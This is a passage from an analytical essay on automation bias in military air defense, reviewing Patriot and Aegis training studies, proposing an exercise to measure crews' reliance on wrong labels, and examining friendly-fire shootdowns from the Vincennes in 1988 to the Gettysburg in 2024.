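Scores fell as the soldiers faced more threats at once and received less help, which supports Hawley and Mares's view that a crew can be competent at routine problems but struggle with harder ones. Nine of the 20 soldiers had only the entry-level certification, and eight had a more advanced one. A low score did not always reflect a mistake, since some soldiers disputed the experts' answers and some said their battery's procedures called for a different response.

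The trainer's designers also put all the relevant data about a track on one page so that soldiers could concentrate on the decision, but this removed the effort of looking for evidence. The scores therefore reflect how well soldiers interpret information in front of them. We can learn little from them about whether the same soldiers would look for that information during a battle, which matters most for automation bias.

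After the training, the soldiers rated their skills in 11 areas, both as they were then and as they had been before it. The ratings improved significantly in six areas, including setting priorities and anticipating what hostile aircraft would do. The average rating for countering wrong classifications rose from 3.72 to 4.33 on a scale from 0 to 7, which narrowly missed significance. Because the soldiers gave both ratings after the training and there was no untrained comparison group, even the significant gains may partly reflect the soldiers' expectation that they had improved. Only six of the 20 soldiers said their earlier Patriot training had always required them to analyze information to counter wrong classifications.

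The researchers also watched two certification events for battalions about to deploy. Crews fought three or four simulated air battles a day, each lasting 20 to 45 minutes, with role players acting as higher headquarters. Evaluators added unexpected situations and sometimes degraded the crews' equipment or communications. This was much closer to what the Defense Science Board had asked for. However, the battles compressed time and prepared crews for intense combat, and did not reproduce a long, quiet watch interrupted by one wrong label.

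For *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers who were operators, trainers or evaluators. The soldiers ranked eight problems by how much each could harm a mission, with 8 as the most harmful. Automation bias averaged 3.0 and was most often ranked least harmful. An incomplete understanding of how the system works averaged 6.9.

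Most soldiers said the Army had stressed the consequences of automation bias so strongly that they would not simply accept the system's recommendation to fire. This may be true, and it would be a change since 2003. But people are poor judges of how much they rely on an aid, and the ranking measured opinions about harm, not how often anyone followed a wrong label. Warrant officers, the Army's technical specialists on the system, were more concerned about automation bias than other soldiers were. Highly experienced soldiers said operators could also rely too much on the software for things other than deciding whether to fire.

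The low ranking also depends on treating the eight problems as separate. Drzymala and colleagues found that soldiers often linked automation bias to poor knowledge of the system, because an operator who doesn't know how a fault affects the display has no reason to question what the display shows. Someone who ranked poor knowledge first may have been worried about the same wrong launch as someone who ranked automation bias first.

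The interviews also support the concern about long duty. According to Drzymala and colleagues, Patriot operators in a war zone typically work 12 to 24 hours at a time, longer than the eight-hour shifts in other accounts. They rarely monitor the system for that long when training at home, so units find it hard to train vigilance before they deploy. The researchers recommended standard measures of how operators supervise the system, because existing evaluations mostly recorded outcomes, such as avoiding friendly fire, and a complacent crew can also achieve those when the software is right.

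### Patriot and Aegis

If training and rules affect automation bias, services that use similar automation differently should make different errors. Kahn and colleagues compared Patriot with Aegis and showed that the two systems have much in common. Both can identify tracks automatically, and Aegis has counterparts to Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes.

The Army and Navy used automation differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, on the grounds that a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors helped identify a track, and they could do so by hand even when the system was in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned sailors that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might be faulty.

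The Navy relied on people but did not always require them to get better evidence before firing. Under the same manual, sailors were to have aircraft look at a contact that did not reply, but to assume it was an enemy if time was short. The Aegis system on the Vincennes had correctly shown the Iranian airliner climbing before the crew shot it down. Kahn and colleagues concluded that the Navy's approach had its own risks, especially under stress.

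Two services are too few to show what caused any difference between them, because they differ in much more than their attitude to automation. A cruiser moves and has more people and sensors than a Patriot battery. Patriot's main task since 1991 has been to stop ballistic missiles, which leaves crews less time for discussion. There is also no count of how many friendly aircraft each service tracked without firing, so nobody can say which made more errors per aircraft.

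The evidence about the services is also uneven. Much of what Kahn and colleagues report about the Army comes from investigators explaining a disaster, who tend to find faults, while much of what they report about the Navy comes from its own manuals, which describe how people should behave. The Gettysburg shootdown, a month after the comparison appeared, also involved an Aegis ship.

A better comparison would follow many units within one service as they changed their training or default mode at different times. If each unit's friendly-fire errors in exercises fell only after it made the change, training or default mode would be a much more convincing explanation than other differences between soldiers and sailors.

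### An exercise that would measure automation bias

Certification events would be a good place to test automation bias, because they already bring together trained crews, simulated battles and expert observers. Researchers could put the same friendly aircraft in every crew's battle, on the same path and at the same moment. For a randomly chosen half of the crews, the software would label the aircraft a missile. The other crews would see the track without a label and have to classify it themselves. The difference in how often the two groups fire would show the label's effect.

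If 20% of crews fire at the mislabeled aircraft and 18% fire at the same aircraft without the label, the track is simply hard to identify, and training people to distrust the software will do little good. If only 5% fire without the label, the label causes most of the errors.

A missing label might make crews suspicious, but it could pass for one of the equipment faults that certification battles already include. To keep both groups equally alert, the crews who saw the wrong label would also have a label missing from another, harmless track.

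The crew must be able to identify the aircraft in the time available, for example from its flight plan or by calling another radar unit. Experts should try the scenario first to confirm this. If identification was not possible, Moray and Inagaki could fairly object that the crew had done nothing wrong. Recordings of the consoles and radio calls would show whether a crew that fired had never looked for the evidence, or had found it and followed the label anyway.

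A third group of crews could see no label but hear the same wrong identification from an officer in a neighboring battery. If they fired as often as the crews with the label, the problem would be trust in any confident source, not specifically in machines. The battle should also include correctly labeled missiles, to show whether crews reject correct labels too.

Omission errors need a separate test, in which the software gives a hostile cruise missile a low priority and another unit reports the missile by voice. The comparison group would see the same missile with no priority assigned. Practice with one kind of failure seems to offer little protection against the other, so each crew could take both tests, in random order.

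The main obstacle is finding enough crews. Each crew should see only one wrong label, because a second would no longer be a surprise. If a wrong label raised the share of crews that fired from 5% to 20%, researchers would need about 75 crews in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a rise to 40%, about 22 in each group would be enough. A Patriot battery must keep at least two certified crews, so finding the 150 crews needed to detect the smaller rise would take around 75 batteries, or several years of certifications as new soldiers replaced old ones.

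## What incident reviews show

Investigators of real shootdowns have wreckage, recorded data and testimony from crews who fired live missiles in war, which no exercise can provide. They have repeatedly found that trained crews acted on wrong information about an aircraft. But that information had several sources, including dead transponders, misread signals and the crews' own expectations, and automation bias explains at most part of each case. The reviews also cannot show how often crews follow a wrong label, because boards of inquiry do not examine cases where the crew caught the mistake.

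One can compare the incidents by asking four questions about each: what the automation displayed, what contrary information the crew could reach in time, whether anyone looked at it, and what else could explain the error. A crew with no way to learn the truth may have made a serious mistake without showing any bias.

### Why failures alone cannot give an error rate

Hawley reported a friendly-fire rate of 18% for American Patriot units in 2003, because two of their 11 engagements destroyed friendly aircraft. The risk to each friendly flight was far smaller. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted about 41,000 coalition flights, so the two losses amount to about one in 20,000 flights. It also estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot fire units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

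Both figures combine the software's errors with the crews' acceptance of them, as the exercise results did, so neither measures automation bias. Neither Hawley's account nor the board's public summary gives the number of times the software wrongly reported a missile.

Studying the shootdowns more closely would not reveal how often crews follow wrong labels, because a mislabeled friendly aircraft is shot down only when a crew trusts the label. Suppose the software mislabels 100 friendly aircraft as hostile. Whether crews follow two of those labels or 90, each shootdown will lead to an inquiry, and every inquiry will find that a crew trusted a wrong label.

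Failures also make crews look more careless than they are. In the model of skill and checking, *v* was the chance that an operator examines the evidence and *r* the chance that someone who examines it sees the mistake. A wrong label gets through with probability 1 − *vr*, and it gets through unexamined with probability 1 − *v*. The share of failures in which nobody looked is therefore

$$\frac{1-v}{1-v\,r}$$

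If crews check the evidence behind 80% of labels and catch 90% of the wrong labels they check, 71% of the errors they miss will be in labels nobody checked. An investigator who saw only the missed errors could easily conclude that crews seldom check.

Incident reviews are also prone to hindsight bias, because people who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how easily someone could have predicted it. An investigator starts with the track that turned out to be a friendly aircraft and searches for clues about it. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 was monitoring up to 50 tracks, according to FlightGlobal, and could not know which one an inquiry would later examine.

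### The Tornado over Kuwait

On the night of March 22, 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both men aboard. The British Ministry of Defence published the RAF inquiry's findings in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The Patriot battery's display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, got no reply and fired in self-defense. The crew had about a minute to decide, and its rules of engagement allowed the shot.

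The software mislabelled the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because the aircraft's descent met its criteria for one, which were very broad so that they covered the many types in use around the world. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. This software fault would have existed however carefully the crew behaved.

IFF failed separately. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, that triggered no cockpit warning. The board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. The battery could send encrypted queries but had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.

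The board also found that a reply to the encrypted query would have prevented both the wrong classification and the launch, because the software treated a missing reply as one of the signs of a missile. When the crew queried the aircraft and got no reply because of its broken transponder, it may have taken this as confirmation of the software's label, even though the label already depended partly on the missing reply.

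A missing reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal was also weak evidence by itself that an aircraft was hostile. The Defense Science Board found that encrypted IFF had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

The crew had few other sources of information because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. The RAF board thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognize the Tornado as friendly. The crew could also have waited, and the board found that the software would probably then have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

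The crew did verify the label, but the check was not independent. It followed a wrong recommendation, though probably nothing available to it contradicted that recommendation when it fired. Someone who stresses automation bias can point to the Army's emphasis on speed and trust in the system, and to training that had not focused on identifying false alarms. FlightGlobal adds that the operators were newly trained and that the battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi missile the day before. All of this could have made the crew slow to doubt the label, but it would also have led an unbiased crew to fire if that crew believed its instructions.

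Whether the label deserved that trust depends on the ratio of friendly aircraft to real missiles. During the war, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles amid the 41,000 coalition flights. If the software had mislabeled one flight in 5,000 as a missile, it would have produced about eight false labels, nearly as many as the real missiles. The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation was suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to these conditions. A crew with a minute to decide could not have worked out whether to trust the label, but the people who set the operating rules could have done so before the war.

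### The F/A-18 over Iraq

After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units put their launchers on standby, so they could not fire until someone made them ready. Hawley describes how this precaution failed less than two weeks later. Electromagnetic interference led the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. Using its own seeker, the interceptor found a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

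The director had acted on a false track without deciding to shoot at it. He either did not know or forgot that the launchers would fire automatically. Doubt about the track would have saved the pilot only if it had kept the director from preparing the launchers. The original flight experiment has no equivalent to this mistake, because a student who pressed a button had chosen the response it stood for.

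Accounts differ on what the software got wrong. In 2007 Hawley wrote that it had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the Defense Science Board described the case the same way. In 2017 he wrote that the track was false and that the F/A-18 was simply in the wrong place. The difference matters for judging the crew. If the software mislabeled a real aircraft, the crew might have caught the mistake from the aircraft's speed or path. If interference created the track, the crew would have learned nothing about the F/A-18 by studying the track's displayed speed and path more closely, and they would probably have needed another radar to see that no missile was there.

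An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because, in its view, he had enough evidence to stop the missile after launch. Hawley called this obvious hindsight bias and thought the reprimand unwarranted, since the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do. He may be right, but a finding reached after the event can still be unbiased. Investigators could test the board's finding by showing the recorded displays, mixed with recordings of real missiles, to crews who do not know the outcome and counting how many abort. If most did, the board's view of the evidence would be hard to dismiss as hindsight.

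### The USS Vincennes and the airliner

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), found that the ship's Aegis system had worked as designed. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. People had to make that identification, contrary to the common claim that Aegis identified the airliner as an F-14 fighter.

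The ship's identification supervisor, a sailor, announced the airliner as an F-14 after he saw a military code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner's transponder sent a code of the kind that civilian aircraft use, and the ship's computers recorded only that code for its track. The supervisor had selected the track as the airliner took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The track moved toward the ship, but his equipment kept reading IFF replies from an area near Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. Fogarty concluded that the military code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there.

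Another operator then attached the F-14 tag to the track on the large display that the captain and his senior officers used. The crew tried to verify the identification, but the sailor who checked the airline schedule wrongly reported no matching flight. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, this was partly because the room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the flight was late.

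There were other signs that the aircraft was civilian. The tactical information coordinator, who passed reports about aircraft to the senior officers, queried the contact again and got only the civilian code. One officer saw that it was slowly climbing, jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft. The captain acknowledged him by raising a hand. The captain held his fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away because the ship had detected no radar signals that a fighter might give off.

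When the aircraft came within about 15 miles, the coordinator began to report that it was losing altitude. It was climbing, as his own console would have shown. The officer who advised the captain on air defense passed the reports on without looking at his own console. He later said of his colleagues, "I had no reason to doubt them." The captain was watching a gun battle with Iranian boats on the large display, which could not show altitude in real time. He decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

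Navy medical specialists who studied the crew's testimony suggested an explanation called scenario fulfillment, in which a person who is convinced of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to make it fit. The coordinator believed an F-14 was attacking, and a descent would fit an attack.

Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism of complacency also applies to this explanation, which names the mismatch between the console and the reports without showing how it arose. Fogarty also considered simpler possibilities. The coordinator might have confused range with altitude on his console, or called out ranges that other people heard as altitudes. Either mistake could have made the aircraft seem to descend, because the range to an approaching aircraft keeps falling. Someone who expected an attack would have been less likely to notice either mistake, so scenario fulfillment could have played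 a part even if the error began as a misreading.

The officers accepted what colleagues told them and neglected correct data from the machine, which is close to the opposite of automation bias. Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. But this was not algorithm aversion either, because nobody is known to have seen the rising altitude and decided the system was wrong. The air-defense adviser did not verify information from a source he trusted. Laboratory participants do the same with an automated aid, which suggests that the habit is not specific to machines.

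Reliance on equipment played a part at the start, when the supervisor trusted an IFF reading without checking which aircraft it came from. Once the tag was on the display, his guess appeared alongside measured data. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, wrote that entering the tag in the system had formed "a positive, authoritative identification". An officer who believed the tag might have thought the identification came from Aegis rather than from the supervisor.

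The regional commander, at the next level of command, could not correct the mistake because he had no independent evidence of what the aircraft was. He had no usable live data link, and the Vincennes had told him the contact was an F-14. He agreed to the engagement after telling the ship to warn the aircraft first.

A nearby frigate, USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft. Her crew read a civilian code and saw the altitude rise to about 11,000 feet, and some of her sailors thought it was a flight of Muslim pilgrims. Her captain judged that it was no threat and turned his attention elsewhere. This suggests a crew could interpret the evidence correctly at the time. But the Sides was not fighting the Iranian boats, and the aircraft was not heading for her, so her crew might not have done better in the Vincennes's position.

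The ship's recordings also show how unreliable testimony can be. Several members of the Vincennes crew remembered the airliner being at about 7,800 feet when the missiles were launched or hit, but it was at about 13,000 feet. It fell through 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the first missile struck. Without the recordings, investigators might have concluded that the aircraft really had been descending and missed the crew's most puzzling error.

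Even with good data, two senior officers disagreed about what the mistaken report of a rapid descent had caused. Crist thought the report may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely that this report alone had been decisive. He also thought the crew would probably have acted no differently without the F-14 label, because the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile". The investigation could establish what the captain heard much better than what he would have done if he had heard something else.

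### Flight PS752

An Iranian air-defense unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran on January 8, 2020, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. In its 2021 final report, Iran's Civil Aviation Organization traced the mistake to a mobile missile launcher that its crew had moved and failed to realign. As a result, the system displayed targets more than 100 degrees off their true direction, and an airliner leaving Tehran seemed to be approaching the city.

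This kind of error is hard to see on the display because it rotates an aircraft's position and course by the same angle, so the two still agree. It does not affect altitude or speed, both of which would have fitted a climbing airliner, so the operator had some contrary evidence but little time to weigh it. A command center that could compare the track with civilian flights would have been a much better check. According to the Iranian account, the operator tried to report the target, his message did not get through, and he fired without the authorization required by procedure.

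On this account, he trusted a wrong display, but he also sought outside information and then acted without it. A more skeptical operator might have waited, but an equally trusting one who followed the rules might have waited too. The case is therefore poor evidence that automation bias was decisive.

The account is also hard to check, because what we know about the operator's reasoning comes mainly from Iran's government, which has an interest in confining the blame to one unit. A Canadian government forensic team, which had no access to the launcher or its crew, reported in 2021 that it had found no evidence of a premeditated attack. It criticized Iran for leaving its airspace open to airliners and for offering little evidence to support its explanation.

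### The USS Gettysburg and the Super Hornets

Early on December 22, 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected. Another passed one or two plane-lengths behind the second jet. The ship's crew had mistaken the jets for cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the armed group that controls much of Yemen. The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation in December 2025.

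Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes weeks of equipment failures before the launch. Link 16, which ships and aircraft use to share positions and identities, had regular outages and was down for about three hours that evening. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system was also faulty, and the two jets appeared as "unknown" rather than "friendly". The investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working, along with distractions among the sailors on watch.

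Other sources of information were also limited. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had reduced its radar coverage so its helicopter could land, and restored coverage only shortly before the launches. A radar aircraft overhead was having equipment problems. The Gettysburg had not taken part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen, and the Houthis responded sooner than her crew expected. Observers aboard believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

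Part of this looks like an omission error, because IFF stopped identifying friendly aircraft reliably and the sailors on watch did not know it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators faulted people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, missing warning signs and failing to voice concerns. Several sailors told investigators that IFF had often failed before, so the crew as a whole had reason to doubt it. But nobody had properly reported the failures up the chain of command, so sailors who had not heard about them could not allow for them.

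The undetected fault does not explain the launch by itself, because the meaning of a missing IFF reply depends on what else a crew believes. Let π be the chance, before the query, that the contact is friendly, and *n* the chance that a friendly aircraft fails to reply. A hostile missile never replies. After a query with no reply, the chance that the contact is friendly is

$$\frac{\pi n}{\pi n + (1-\pi)}$$

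The table gives this chance for some invented values.

| What the crew believes about friendly aircraft | IFF seems to work (*n* = 2%) | Crew knows IFF is faulty (*n* = 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Some may still be flying (π = 50%) | 2% | 38% |
| Almost certainly all have landed (π = 5%) | 0.1% | 3% |

A warning about the IFF fault would give a crew little reason to hold its fire if it thought all friendly aircraft had landed. The belief that everyone was back aboard could therefore have led to the launch even if the sailors had known exactly what was wrong with their equipment. Air Force Times reports that some communications went unacknowledged as the aircraft returned, so the belief may have come from poor coordination with the carrier. If the display showed no friendly aircraft, however, it would have reinforced the belief, and the crew's reliance on it would again be an omission error.

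The Navy emphasized people and preparation, listing too little integrated training, a lack of forceful backup aboard the cruiser and poor cohesion in the strike group in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025). TWZ reports that the Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. A crew with more practice alongside the carrier might have known when to expect its aircraft and asked why none showed as friendly. These findings are compatible with an omission error because they help explain why nobody noticed the fault.

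A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. This fits Ding's argument that such accidents stem partly from how armed forces acquire software.

It is less clear that the crew made a commission error. "Unknown" is not a recommendation to fire, and none of these accounts establishes whether software or a sailor first misidentified the jets as cruise missiles. The crew's mistake could have been inferring "hostile" from "unknown", which people can do without a machine.

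A spoken objection did not end the confusion quickly. After the launches began, someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us," but the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire or break off the engagement for almost five minutes. TWZ also reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Trust in a display could have contributed, but so could noise, crowded radio circuits and uncertainty about which ship was shooting at what.

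### Two standards for judging a captain

The investigators judged the Gettysburg captain's decision against the "totality of information" available to him and called it "neither reasonable nor prudent". In 1988 Crowe judged the Vincennes captain by what was in his mind at the time and concluded that there was "no other prudent or responsible course".

The verdicts might have been reversed if each captain had been judged by the standard applied to the other. The data aboard the Vincennes showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian code, so her captain's decision looks much worse when measured against all the available information. The Gettysburg's captain had a poor grasp of the situation, and investigators found that his team was unable to help him regain it. He might have looked more reasonable if judged only by what he believed.

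The standard investigators choose also affects how much automation bias they find. Someone nearly always has information that would have prevented a friendly-fire incident, even if that person is only the pilot of the target. Almost every such incident therefore involves neglected evidence if investigators count everything that anyone knew, but fewer do if they count only what the crew could have learned with reasonable effort in the time it had. The number of inquiries that blame over-reliance on technology would partly depend on which standard the investigators used.

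### The losses of 2026

Two friendly-fire cases from 2026 do not yet support any conclusion about automation bias. Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, reportedly shot down by a Kuwaiti fighter, and another US aircraft reportedly hit an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. Press reports of who shot whom do not include the information needed to judge whether automation misled the pilots who fired: what their displays showed, whether IFF was working, what controllers had told them and how long they had to decide.

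Early accounts of an incident can be wrong about the details a diagnosis depends on. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared Crowe's early statements about Flight 655 with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had said that the aircraft was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its usual air corridor. It was higher, climbing, and inside the corridor. Anyone who relied on the early version would have tried to explain why the airliner dived at a warship rather than why the crew mistakenly believed it was diving.

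If the reports about 2026 are right, fighter pilots fired the weapons in both cases. They use different displays from a Patriot crew and may be able to see the other aircraft, so even a full investigation would be less informative about air-defense crews than the Patriot and Aegis cases are.

### The cases by type of error

| Incident | Commission error | Omission error | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
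| Tornado, 2003 | Possible. The crew followed a wrong label, but its IFF check depended on the same broken transponder. | No clear sign | Broad classification criteria, missing IFF codes, poor communications, training to fire early |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Partial. The director acted on a false track but did not mean to fire. | No clear sign | Radar interference, automatic mode, confusion about what "ready" would do |
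| Flight 655, 1988 | Unlikely as the main error. Officers trusted colleagues over correct system data. | No. The system displayed the climb. | IFF code linked to the wrong aircraft, scenario fulfillment or a misread console, a gun battle |
| Flight PS752, 2020 | Possible. The operator acted on a wrong direction, though altitude and speed fitted an airliner. | No clear sign | Misaligned launcher, lost message, firing without authorization, open airspace |
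| Super Hornets, 2024 | Unclear. The source of the cruise-missile identification is uncertain. | Probable. Sailors on watch did not notice that IFF had failed. | Belief that all aircraft had landed, little joint training, weak backup, command failures |
| F-15Es and F-16, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
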